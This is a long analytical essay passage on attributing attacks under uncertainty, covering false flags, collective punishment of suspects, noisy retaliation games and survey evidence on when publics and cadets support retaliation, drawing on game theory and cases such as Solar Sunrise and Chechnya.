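The denial itself shouldn't much sway a defender that has already allowed for forgery. Guilty and innocent suspects would both say they were framed, so by Bayes' rule the claim isn't evidence either way. It may work better on allies and voters, who can't see the secret evidence. Talos warns that a guilty state could support its denial by citing outside researchers who had blamed someone else. It adds that organizations with the best intelligence may be the least willing to share it, because sharing it could reveal how they got it.

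A suspect can't keep claiming indefinitely that it was framed. If the evidence in each of five attacks is 75% likely to be genuine, and the cases are independent, the chance that all five are forgeries is about 0.1%. The defender could then respond to the series even though no single case meets its standard of proof. The cases might not be independent, though, since one persistent impostor could have faked all five.

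### Do false flags usually fail?

Chichester said that British capabilities would "ultimately identify" attackers who tried to hide their identity. The known cases support this. After hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate attacked the French broadcaster TV5Monde in April 2015, French police had blamed a Russian group by June, according to Sophos' *IRON TWILIGHT Supports Active Measures*. Such attempts are likely to fail because a single inconsistent detail may be enough for investigators to expose an impostor, and an intelligence agency may already be watching the impostor's own networks.

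A false flag that works goes into the records as someone else's attack. If investigators exposed 10 false flags, the list of known cases would contain 10 whether attackers had carried out 20 or 200. British officials said they knew of no public incident wrongly blamed on Iran because of Turla, but they wouldn't know of one if the deception had worked.

A better test would recheck old attributions using evidence the original investigators didn't have, such as leaked documents or defectors' testimony. The share that turned out to be wrong would give some idea of how many false flags had succeeded.

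Exposure can also come too late to matter. If an attacker starts one false flag a year and each takes two years to expose, about two will be undiscovered at any time, even if every one is eventually exposed. And exposure doesn't guarantee punishment. The GRU officers charged over the Olympics attack lived in Russia, out of reach of American courts.

### Starting a fight between others

Cold War strategists worried that a third country might trick the superpowers into fighting each other. Herman Kahn called such a conflict "catalytic war" in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). A small state might, for example, destroy an American city, hoping that Washington would blame Moscow.

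Such a plan works only if several things go right. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the defender believes the false evidence, a 40% chance that it then retaliates before learning the truth, and a 50% chance that the innocent state strikes back. The plan then has only a 10% chance of success. If it fails, the provoker may end up with two powerful enemies.

A Cold War forgery shows how quick exposure can defeat such a plan, though the forgery aimed at much less than war. Before the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics, Soviet intelligence circulated fake Ku Klux Klan leaflets threatening African athletes. According to the political scientist Thomas Rid, quoted in the South China Morning Post article, the US government exposed the forgery very quickly and no African athletes withdrew.

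A provoker doesn't always need to deceive anyone about who it is. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström model two countries that each choose between a hawkish and a dovish policy without knowing the other's preferences. An extremist who knows one country's preferences can send a public message, such as a provocative act.

If each country becomes more hawkish when it expects the other to be hawkish, a hawkish extremist can make conflict more likely by sending a message that makes one country more aggressive. The other country expects this and becomes more aggressive too. If each country instead backs down when it expects a fight, only a dovish extremist can manipulate them, by making one country more conciliatory and the other more aggressive.

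Better attribution could prevent a catalytic war by exposing the third country. It would do little against the extremist in this model, because both countries already know who sent the message.

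## Punishing every plausible suspect

A defender that can't tell who attacked it could threaten collective punishment, which means punishing everyone who might have done it. The defender doesn't need to identify the attacker, so the attacker gains nothing by framing a rival unless it also clears itself of suspicion. The threat may also give the suspects a reason to stop one another. Schild's *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* cites a recent example from Italian football, where the interior ministry banned Roma and Fiorentina fans from travelling for the rest of the season after violent clashes on a highway.

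### Making a team pay together

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied the same problem inside firms, where a manager may see what a team produces but not how hard each member worked. Suppose each of five people can work hard, which costs them 30 and adds 100 to the team's income. If they share the income equally, each person's work earns them only 20, so nobody works hard. Holmstrom's solution is to pay the team nothing unless its income reaches the full 500. If the others work hard, anyone who slacks then loses 100 to save 30.

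An outsider has to enforce this rule, because the members themselves would rather share a disappointing income than give it up. A defender has a similar problem. With five equally likely suspects, each is only 20% likely to be guilty, and the defenders in the earlier examples wanted to be at least 50% sure before they retaliated, so they would punish nobody if they decided case by case. Collective punishment therefore usually requires the defender to commit to it beforehand.

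Holmstrom's rule also assumes that people don't mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, shows that the rule can fail when they do. Among schemes that pay out everything the team earns, a "massacre" contract works in the widest range of cases. It punishes every member except one when the result is poor.

Members of a group may also know who is guilty when outsiders don't. In 1996 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin used this idea to explain how ethnic groups can live together peacefully. In some cases, people expect a dispute between two individuals to spread to both groups, and fear of this keeps the peace. In others, each group ignores offences by the other group's members because it expects that group to punish its own offenders.

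Collective punishment can push a group to police itself, but only if its members can identify and restrain the culprit. Hamas could usually restrain Islamic Jihad in Gaza, but North Korea can't restrain Russian military intelligence. North Korea might still tell the defender what it knows about a Russian attack. The defender would then have to judge whether the tip was honest, since every suspect would have a reason to blame another.

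### Why the threat shrinks as the list grows

If any violation brings punishment on everyone, a suspect's own restraint spares it punishment only when nobody else violates. Suppose each suspect has an independent 10% chance of violating. With five suspects, the chance that the other four all hold back is 0.9⁴, or 66%, and with ten suspects, the chance that the other nine do is 0.9⁹, or 39%.

| Number of suspects | Chance that all the others hold back | Innocent suspects punished for each guilty one |
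|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 66% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 39% | 5.5 |
| 20 | 14% | 7.8 |

If the penalty is 100 and the defender notices every violation, the effective threat is 66 with five suspects and 39 with ten. A suspect that would gain 50 from a violation therefore refrains in the group of five but not the group of ten.

Collective punishment can also have two stable outcomes, one where nobody violates and one where everybody does. Suppose each of ten suspects would gain 50 from violating. If the other nine hold back, violating brings a penalty of 100, so it isn't worthwhile. But if even one other suspect is certain to violate, everyone will be punished anyway, so the rest may as well take the 50. Collective punishment could therefore produce the kind of crime wave that cannot occur in Baliga and colleagues' model.

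The defender could avoid this by punishing every suspect separately for each violation. A suspect's own violation would then always add 100 to its penalty. But a suspect that held back in the group of ten would still expect a penalty of 90 for what the others did. The defender would also need a penalty it can repeat, such as a fine, rather than one that is hard to repeat, such as overthrowing a regime.

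### Pollution from many farms

Penalties that add up are more practical when the harm comes in small amounts. Fertilizer from many farms can pollute the same river, and a monitoring station can measure the total pollution but not each farm's share. *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1985), a conference paper that became a standard journal article in 1988, proposes basing each farm's payment on the total.

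Suppose five farms pollute a river and each unit of pollution does $10 of damage. If every farm pays $10 for each unit in the river, a farm that cuts its own pollution by one unit saves $10, whatever the others do. If the farms split the bill instead, that farm saves only $2. Charging every farm in full gives each one the right incentive, but it collects $50 for every $10 of damage. The regulator can reduce this burden by charging only for pollution above a target and paying the farms when the total is below it.

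The tax may work even if nobody ever pays it. Segerson and Wu (2006) study a regulator that lets farmers cut pollution voluntarily and threatens a group tax if they miss the target. This combination can lead farmers to meet the target at the lowest possible cost, even if the regulator knows nothing about individual farms. But worse equilibria may also exist, depending on how the tax is designed and whether the regulator can apply it retroactively.

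American courts have sometimes divided damages among the companies that might have caused a harm. In 1980 the California Supreme Court allowed claims against the makers of DES, a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. The daughters often couldn't find out which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from each company in proportion to its market share. This helps compensate victims, but it gives companies a weaker incentive to be careful. A company with a fifth of the market would save only a fifth of the damages it prevented by making its pills safer.

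### Price wars when nobody has cheated

Parties that deal with one another repeatedly can punish a suspected violation by suspending cooperation. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this in 1984 for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit their sales to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others sell, so it can't tell whether a low price means that another firm cheated or that demand was weak.

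Suppose a firm earns 10 in a normal month, 14 in a month when it cheats and 4 in a month of price war. The price collapses in 10% of months when nobody cheats and in 40% of months when one firm does. If the firms care as much about future profits as present ones, a two-month price war after each collapse is too short to deter cheating, but a three-month war is long enough.

Then nobody cheats, but weak demand still causes collapses. The cartel spends on average three of every 13 months in price wars, which lowers each firm's average profit from 10 to 8.6. Every firm can work out that the others are innocent, but if they called off the wars for that reason, cheating would become profitable.

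In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin showed under what conditions a group can avoid most of this waste. The main condition is that no member's violation, or mixture of violations, changes the probabilities of the signals in the same way as another member's. The signals must also distinguish between each member's own possible actions. If both conditions hold and the members are patient enough, they can do almost as well as if they could see one another's actions.

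They do this by moving future profits from one member to another instead of destroying them. Suppose firms A and B sell in two regions, north and south, and the price in each region collapses in 10% of months when nobody cheats. If A cheats, the chance of a collapse rises to 40% in the north and 20% in the south. If B cheats, these two chances are reversed. The firms agree that A pays B 20 after each northern collapse and B pays A 20 after each southern one.

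If A cheats, its expected payments rise by 0.3 × 20 = 6 and its expected receipts by 0.1 × 20 = 2, so it loses 4. That cancels the gain from cheating, and a slightly larger payment would make cheating a net loss. When nobody cheats, the payments balance on average and no price war is necessary. If cheating by either firm had the same effect in both regions, these payments could not deter it, and the firms would need price wars again.

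Even weak evidence can be a good reason not to punish everyone. In this example, a northern collapse is only twice as likely when A cheats as when B does. Moving benefits from one suspect to another works best among partners in a treaty or trading arrangement, because they have benefits to move. A defender facing several hostile states may have nothing to take from one and give to another. The scheme would also fail against a perfect false flag, because an attack by A would then produce the same evidence as an attack by B.

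### Laboratory results

In *Testing the Effectiveness and Endorsement of Collective Punishment*, Schild and colleagues used a game in which people could lie without being caught individually. Each participant privately wrote down a number, then saw a random number on a screen, and earned money by saying that the two matched. The researchers couldn't tell who was lying, but they could tell when a group reported more matches than chance would produce. In four experiments, collective punishment reduced dishonesty by roughly 40%, about as much as individual punishment does in other studies. The experiments and two further surveys had 11,020 participants in total.

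Fear of the penalty may explain only part of this. Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues ran the same kind of game with 1,556 people in *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment*. One group faced a collective penalty if lying exceeded a certain level, but the penalty was smaller than what an individual gained by lying. Another group was told only that lying should not exceed that level. Both groups lied less than a comparison group that faced no punishment, and those who heard only the message lied least. A defender's disapproval is unlikely to have as much effect on a hostile government.

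Other experiments have been less encouraging. *Collective sanctions* (Chapkovskii, 2018) found no support for the idea that such sanctions are effective in any of the three settings it tested: contributions to a public good, cooperation between groups, and punishment by peers. The result on peers is especially relevant because a large part of the case for punishing all suspects is the hope that they will police one another.

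### Shelling in Chechnya

Most research on civil wars finds that indiscriminate violence by governments backfires. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) mentions a review that cites at least 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which such violence led to more insurgent violence. But such cases are easy to misread. After German soldiers razed the Russian village of Liakhovo in the Second World War, existing partisan bands in the area split up because it had become too dangerous to gather in large groups. The number of bands rose from 39 to 74 as a result, which could be mistaken for a surge in recruitment.

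Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it didn't shell. The study covered 159 strikes, which killed at least 265 people. In the shelled villages, the average number of insurgent attacks fell from 2.11 in the 90 days before a strike to 1.50 in the 90 days after. In the comparison villages, it fell from 2.15 to 2.05. The drop was 0.51 attacks larger in the shelled villages, a reduction of 24%. Attacks didn't increase in neighbouring villages, so the insurgents don't seem to have simply moved there.

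This result is weak evidence about whether collective punishment works as a threat. About 71% of the shelling came from a base whose doctrine called for firing at random times, without evidence of enemy movement. Most of the rest resulted from drunkenness or accidents. If so, a village was equally likely to be shelled whether or not insurgents attacked from it, and by the basic condition for deterrence, the effective threat was zero. Villagers may still have believed that attacks made shelling more likely. Lyall suggests that shelling can also disrupt insurgents' supplies and turn local people against them.

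Duck of Minerva's *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009) doubts that the shelling was truly random. *Random or Retributive?* (2016) argues that researchers have overlooked the difference between random and retaliatory violence, and questions how much a local, short-term fall in attacks can show about either. Lyall also warns against inferring who wins a war from what happens in 90 days.

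Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes a longer study of Chechnya by Yuri Zhukov, which covers 35,130 acts of government violence and 9,451 acts of rebel violence from 2000 to 2012. Zhukov found that governments do worst when they use some repression but not enough to stop the rebels from escalating. Data from 71 other countries gave similar results. A government that starts punishing whole communities and then holds back could therefore end up worse off than if it had never started.

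### House demolitions

In *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015) studied Israel's demolitions of Palestinian houses during the second Palestinian uprising, which allow a comparison between punishment linked to particular attackers and destruction that isn't. The army demolished 628 houses, home to about 4,100 people, as punishment because a resident had carried out an attack or was suspected of involvement in one. In 2004 and 2005 it also demolished 1,172 houses because of their location, for example near the Egyptian border.

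About two additional punitive demolitions in a district led to 11.7% fewer suicide attackers from that district the following month. The effect then faded, and demolitions elsewhere in the region had no significant effect. This pattern is odd if potential attackers were weighing the risk to their families, because the same policy applied everywhere. It looks more like a reaction to recent destruction nearby.

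About eight additional demolitions of houses chosen for their location were associated with 48.7% more suicide attackers. This finding is less secure because it was statistically significant only when the researchers both left out Rafah, where the army had demolished hundreds of houses, and grouped the data by district rather than by town or village.

Benmelech and colleagues conclude that selective punishment works and indiscriminate punishment backfires. Punitive demolitions still required attribution, because the army had to decide who the attacker was before it could punish the relatives, who may have done nothing. Israeli officials cited cases in which relatives had contacted the army to stop an attack and save their house, which is the kind of policing that collective punishment is supposed to encourage. But relatives are much better placed than most neighbours to know about a planned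 attack.

Much of the disagreement between studies probably comes from such differences. A family may be able to save its house by stopping a relative from attacking, but not if the house is targeted for being near a border. Violence can also reduce attacks at first by scattering the attackers, but give others a reason to join them later, so the result may depend on how long researchers count attacks. In laboratory experiments, participants lose a little money but no relatives, and no armed group tries to recruit them afterwards.

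### Holding every possible supplier responsible

Some proposals for deterring nuclear terrorism would punish a state without proof that it had supplied the bomb. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the columnist Charles Krauthammer suggested that the United States treat any nuclear explosion on its own or its allies' territory as a North Korean attack. He acknowledged that this would work only while there was a single rogue nuclear state. The same year, the former diplomat Robert Gallucci suggested that the United States also threaten states that carelessly let their nuclear material reach terrorists.

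The dilution described above would only slightly weaken a threat against every possible supplier, because leaks are rare. Suppose each of the nine nuclear-armed states has a 1% chance of leaking a weapon in a given period. The chance that the other eight all keep theirs secure is 92%, so each state's own precautions would nearly always matter.

Nobody would believe the threat. The United States is one of the nine nuclear-armed states, and it would not attack Britain and France because terrorists had used a bomb of unknown origin. Attacking Russia or China could start a nuclear war. If the threat covered only hostile states, a bomb leaked from a friendly state could lead the United States to attack countries that had kept their own weapons secure.

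Shared financial liability is more believable. Under American law, if an accident at one nuclear power plant exceeds that plant's insurance, every reactor operator has to contribute, up to more than $150 million per reactor. The industry also inspects its own plants through an organization it founded in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. States that hold weapons-grade material could set up a similar fund and inspect one another's storage sites. Each state would then have a reason to care about the others' security, and could get its money back if forensic evidence cleared it. Liability would be a weak deterrent to a government that wanted to arm terrorists, but it could reduce theft and carelessness.

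### Law, morality and the innocent

International law severely restricts collective punishment. The Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits it against civilians under occupation. Outside war, a wronged state may normally take countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation, only against the state responsible. It may still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as cutting voluntary aid to every suspect.

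Human rights organizations have argued before Israel's Supreme Court that punitive demolitions are a war crime because they punish people for what others did. Israeli officials reply that the Fourth Geneva Convention allows an occupying army to destroy property when military operations make this absolutely necessary. The court has repeatedly declined to intervene. The officials' reply seems weak when demolitions are meant to frighten future attackers, since that aim would justify destroying almost anything an attacker's family valued.

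The main moral objection is that punishment should go only to those who deserve it. Schild contrasts this with the consequentialist view that punishing innocent people can be justified if it prevents enough harm. A government that relies on this defence needs good evidence that its policy works, and an 11.7% reduction that fades after a month is a small benefit compared with the harm of thousands of people losing their homes.

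Another defence is that the group shares the blame because it could have stopped the culprit. Pereira, Berent and colleagues (2015), in *Collective punishment depends on collective responsibility and political organization*, found that people support collective punishment more when they see the group as collectively responsible, especially if the group is democratic. This is a reasonable argument for punishing a government that knowingly shelters hackers, but a much weaker one for broad sanctions, which would fall mostly on citizens who may have no say in what their government does.

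A 1948 American case suggests a narrower approach, which holds suspects liable only if they did something wrong and can't clear themselves. Two hunters had carelessly fired toward a third man, a shot hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose it was. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he hadn't caused the injury.

A treaty could work similarly by penalizing only those suspects that refuse an inspection after an unexplained violation. An innocent member could avoid the penalty by accepting the inspection, while a guilty one would have to choose between being punished for refusing and risking discovery. This would require inspections that can clear the innocent and members that trust the inspectors not to steal their secrets.

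## Retaliation against the wrong party and how it escalates

In most of the models discussed so far, the game ends when the defender retaliates. A real state can hit back, and one that did nothing wrong will probably see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. Game theorists study such exchanges with a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players sometimes make mistakes.

### How one mistake echoes

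In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the other player 8. Each player earns 6 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 8 and the other player loses 2. A player always earns more by defecting in a single round, but over many rounds each player can punish the other's defections.

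The best-known strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1980, but it performs poorly when players make mistakes. Suppose A and B both play tit for tat, and A defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
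| 2 | Defects by accident | Cooperates |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects |

The two players keep taking turns punishing each other until one of them makes another mistake. If the player about to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating, but if the player about to cooperate defects by accident, both defect in every round until the next mistake.

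In the long run they cooperate only half the time, however rare mistakes are. A's move in round 100 copies B's move in round 99, which copies A's move in round 98, and so on back to the start. If each move has a probability ε of coming out wrong, the chance of cooperation in round *t* is

1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2ε)ᵗ.

The second term shrinks toward zero whenever mistakes are possible. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of cooperation drops to 57% by round 100. At 0.1%, the same drop takes 1,000 rounds, but the chance still ends up at 50%. Average earnings fall from 6 points a round to 3.

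This calculation assumes accidental cooperation is as likely as accidental defection. If players sometimes mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one but never the reverse, two tit-for-tat players eventually stop cooperating altogether.

### Generosity, contrition and patience

A generous player ignores some defections. If both players let one defection in ten go unpunished and the error rate is 1%, they cooperate 92% of the time instead of 50%. Against an opponent that always defects, this generosity loses 0.2 points a round and gives the opponent 0.8, far less than the 6 points the opponent could earn by cooperating. The opponent does better by always defecting only if the generous player forgives more than 75% of defections. That limit would be 33% if cooperating gave the other player 3 points instead of 8, so a player can safely forgive more defections when cooperation is worth more.

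A contrite player accepts punishment for its own mistakes. In the example above, A would cooperate in round 4 instead of retaliating for B's defection, which would end the exchange. An exploiter gains almost nothing from contrition, because a contrite player still retaliates for every unprovoked defection. But contrition works only if A knows it made a mistake. If A cooperated and B misread the move, A would see B's response as unprovoked and retaliate.

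Wu and Axelrod (1995) found in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that generosity works very well against players that haven't adapted to errors, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster among players that have.

Tit for two tats defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row, so a single accidental defection doesn't provoke retaliation. An opponent can exploit this by defecting every other round, which earns it an average of 7 points a round, one more than by cooperating, and lowers the average for tit for two tats from 6 to 2. *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) describes the same tradeoff more generally, with the strategies that perform best under noise forgiving as much as possible, which also makes them easier to exploit.

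People seem to become more patient when they know that mistakes happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play the game for money. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing. In most sessions, a computer reversed some moves at random, and players couldn't tell whether a partner had meant to defect. The results below are for the version in which cooperating costs 2 points and gives the other player 8.

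| Share of moves reversed | Overall cooperation | Players who still cooperated after a partner's first defection | Players using uncooperative strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 16% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 11% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 23% |

Patience also raised a player's expected score. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated how many points each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies that participants used. With 1/8 of moves reversed, tit for two tats would earn 29.7 points per game, compared with 29.0 for tit for tat and 21.0 for always defecting. A player could score 0.2% higher by defecting once at the start to exploit the others' patience, but hardly anyone tried this.

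When cooperating gave the other player only 3 points, many more participants defected, and tit for two tats would earn 1.5 points compared with 3.7 for always defecting. A defender facing mostly hostile actors is closer to this case.

### Adding a third party

These players may wonder whether a defection was an accident, but they always know who did it. Suppose instead that C attacks the defender, the evidence points to B, and the defender retaliates against B. B did nothing, so it has a grievance and strikes back. The defender then takes B's response as proof that B was hostile all along. Contrition can't end this exchange, because B has nothing to regret and the defender doesn't know it retaliated against the wrong party.

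Meanwhile, C has learned that it can attack safely. Blame dilution may also reduce suspicion of C, because the defender has provoked B into attacking more often. Even if the evidence correctly pointed to C after the next attack, the defender might still suspect B too much to act on that evidence.

According to Edwards and colleagues, an accident or a third party can end the peace between two states only if the victim finds it worthwhile to blame the wrong state and the blamed state then finds it worthwhile to attack in return. They also point out that a state much worse at attribution than its rival is likely to be attacked, so it may strike first because it has little to lose. Peace could therefore become more stable if both sides improved their attribution.

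### Cycles of fighting and peace

A conflict can continue long after everyone has forgotten who started it. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models two groups that take turns acting. Each prefers peace if it expects peace from the other and fighting if it expects fighting, but there is a small chance that a group is aggressive and always fights. Groups sometimes mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one, but never the reverse. Whoever is acting for a group sees only the other group's latest act and doesn't know how the conflict began.

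Suppose each group has a 10% chance of being aggressive, and a peaceful act looks hostile 5% of the time. If the very first act looks hostile, the chance that the other group is aggressive rises to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69%.

The group that saw it fights back, the other group responds in kind, and the fighting continues.

As time passes, the fighting becomes weaker evidence of aggression, because there have been more chances for a mistake to start it. By turn 5, there is a 23% chance that a misreading has started a fight between two peaceful groups, so someone who sees a hostile act on that turn should put the chance that the other group is aggressive at only 33%. By turn 8, the chance that the other group is aggressive is just under 25%. A group willing to risk peace once that chance is below 25% does so on turn 8. If the other group is peaceful, the fighting then stops until the next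 misreading.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's 2023 model, making misreadings rarer reduces conflict surprisingly little, because a hostile act becomes stronger evidence of aggression and a group takes longer to suspect a misreading. By the model's formulas, if misreadings fell from 5% to 1% and the payoffs stayed the same, the groups would risk peace every 34 turns instead of every eight. Two peaceful groups would still spend 16% of their turns in conflict, down from 20%. As misreadings become vanishingly rare, this share levels off at about 14.5%.

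The fixed timetable is artificial, but the cycles continue without it. If the groups don't know how much time has passed, they risk peace at random instead. The cycles depend much more on ignorance about the past. A group that learned that its own misread act had started the fighting would realize that it couldn't infer the other side's intentions from their hostility, and would make peace. An attack by an outsider would have the same effect as a misreading if one group blamed the other for it.

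Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Colombia, where the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948 led to riots in Bogotá. The Conservatives saw the riots as a Liberal move against them, and a civil war followed. In 1957 some of the most hard-line leaders took the lead in reaching a power-sharing agreement. The agreement fits their model's prediction that even suspicious groups eventually try peace, although exhaustion or a change in the balance of power could also explain it.

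### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998 the United States was sending about 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf for possible action against Iraq. According to the National Security Archive (2023), the Solar Sunrise intruders broke into at least 11 American military systems that month. Investigators found that the intruders had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq.

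The systems were unclassified, but the military used them for logistics and administration, so an attack on them could have disrupted the deployment. A later briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, describes a coordinated strategic attack as the worst case and hackers as the most likely explanation. The intruders hadn't damaged any systems or data, and some of their behavior resembled a hackers' game. But they had hidden their location by connecting through a series of other computers, including some at Harvard.

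Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said that after about a week officials were convinced the culprits were "probably hackers", though the overseas link left some doubt (Kozaryn, *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, 1998). Officials told reporters that they had no evidence of an attempt to disrupt the deployment (Democracy Now!, *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems*, 1998). On February 26, Carlin's *Hacker breaks into Pentagon computer* (1998) still listed teenagers, Saddam Hussein, Hamas, North Korea and a drug cartel as possible culprits. The same day, the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California who had been guided by an older Israeli teenager.

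The earlier account from Baliga and colleagues makes the episode sound closer to war. Neither Hamre nor the Joint Chiefs' briefing mentions a strike team, and both suggest that officials seriously suspected Iraq but never firmly concluded it was responsible. The episode is therefore better evidence for the value of patience than for the danger of misidentification. Officials could also wait at fairly little risk, because the intruders had done little damage. If the intruders had shut down the logistics systems during the deployment, officials might not have felt able to investigate for three weeks.

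### When mistaken blame leads to force

In other cases, governments did use force. The American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbor in February 1898, killing more than 250 people. Many Americans blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. A US Navy study concluded in 1976 that a fire in a coal bunker had probably caused the explosion. In August 1964 the United States bombed North Vietnam after reports of a second attack on its destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. The first attack, two days earlier, was real, but the second almost certainly never happened.

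A shooting in 1982 led to an exchange much like the one between the defender, B and C. Gunmen from Abu Nidal's Palestinian group shot the Israeli ambassador in London. Israel responded by bombing the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in Lebanon, although Abu Nidal was the PLO's bitter enemy. The PLO shelled northern Israel in return, and Israel invaded Lebanon three days after the shooting. But Israel may not have blamed the PLO by mistake, since Israeli leaders had been planning an invasion for months.

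In all these cases, the accused was already an adversary and some leaders had other reasons to fight, so it is hard to tell how much the false or doubtful accusation mattered. The cases also don't show how often mistaken blame leads to force. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of incidents in which the culprit was uncertain, including those where the government held back. As with false flags, the list would still omit mistakes that nobody corrected.

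### Does uncertainty slow escalation?

Doubt about the culprit also gives leaders a reason to wait. Edwards and colleagues assume that doing nothing harms a defender less when it doesn't know who attacked, because the public is more forgiving, and that a futile accusation does more harm when there is little evidence behind it. In *Cycles of Conflict*, leaders tend to fight when they are confident that the other side started the fighting and to be peaceful when they are unsure.

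Restraint in real cases is harder to interpret. Edwards and colleagues mention that the United States didn't publicly retaliate for the Chinese theft of personal data on 21.5 million federal employees, or for Iranian cyberattacks. But Washington had a good idea who was responsible in both cases, so fear of escalation or the lack of a suitable response probably explains more of its restraint than uncertainty about the culprit does.

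Uncertainty restrains leaders only if they recognize it. A government that already expects an attack from a particular rival may feel certain on weak evidence, as many Americans did about Spain in 1898. Publicity can also make waiting harder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that the attention to Solar Sunrise increased pressure for a quick response.

The other drawback is that doubt about the culprit protects attackers. In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, reversing 1/16 of the moves made players much more patient without reducing cooperation. Reversing 1/8 also left them more patient than players in a game without errors, but cooperation fell to 59%. Uncertainty may therefore calm a conflict until there is so much that weaker deterrence outweighs the benefit.

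A defender can avoid part of this tradeoff by delaying punishment instead of giving it up. Tit for two tats never punishes a single offence, so an attacker can count on committing one without being punished. When American officials waited three weeks in 1998, by contrast, the FBI still caught the teenagers.

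## What officials and the public do when blame is uncertain

In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a defender retaliates against a suspect once its suspicion passes a threshold. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by asking members of the public and military cadets about imaginary attacks and putting officials through simulated crises. The 2022 Nord Stream explosions show how governments behaved in a real case that stayed open for years.

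### How sure does the public want to be?

In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to imaginary cyberattacks on the United States. In one scenario, intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China was responsible, and in another, 40% certain that it was Britain. The scenarios also varied the form of retaliation and the risk of escalation.

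Support for retaliation fell as certainty about who was responsible fell. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) puts the certainty needed for public support at about 60%.

The threshold also depended on the suspect. At 50% certainty, respondents were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

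The model allows for this, because a defender may gain less from punishing an ally. But some respondents may have counted China's reputation twice. Suppose the agencies put the chance that China is guilty at 50% after taking its record into account, and a respondent then triples the odds because China is a rival. Suspicion of China rises to 75%, enough for retaliation. If the agencies also put Britain at 50% and the respondent divides the odds by three, suspicion of Britain falls to 25%. A defender that reasons this way lets its friends escape punishment more often than the evidence justifies. The survey responses don't show whether people made this mistake or were sensibly reluctant to punish an ally.

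People can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In *Can you have it both ways?*, Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) argue that the victims of an unclaimed attack are more likely than outsiders to be angry, and that anger makes people feel certain on limited evidence. Their experiment with an imaginary terrorist attack gave this some support.

Leaders disagree too. After the 2016 theft of Democratic Party emails, President Obama and prominent Republican senators called for aggressive measures against Russia, while President-elect Trump suggested that Russia's role was unclear and that retaliation was inappropriate (Kreps and Das, 2017, *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*).

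### When everyone knows the sponsor

A state can also act through someone else so that it can deny its role, even if few people believe the denial. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) tested this on 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet read about an attack that killed or wounded four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and it used either cyber or conventional weapons.

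When cadets read that the Iranian army had attacked, 27% wanted an armed attack on Iran. When they read that an Iranian-sponsored group had attacked, only 7% did, although 71% of the cadets who read that version thought the group's ties to Iran were strong. Iran could therefore cut its risk of an armed strike by about three-quarters by using a proxy that most people connected with it. When the group had no named sponsor, 72% of cadets wanted to retaliate against the group and 8% against the state they thought was most likely behind it.

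Suspicion of Iran was high but support for striking it was low, which doesn't fit a simple threshold. One reason is that the cadets had another guilty party to punish, the group itself. Some also worried about widening the war, and one wrote that the United States "cannot necessarily prove" Iran's backing.

Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but less intense. The claim about intensity is better supported. They counted a response as escalation if it answered a cyberattack with armed force, or a proxy's attack with an attack on its sponsor. By this measure, 41% of cadets escalated after cyberattacks and 5% after armed attacks. But a cadet responding to an armed attack by the Iranian army could not escalate, because the attack was already at the top of the scale.

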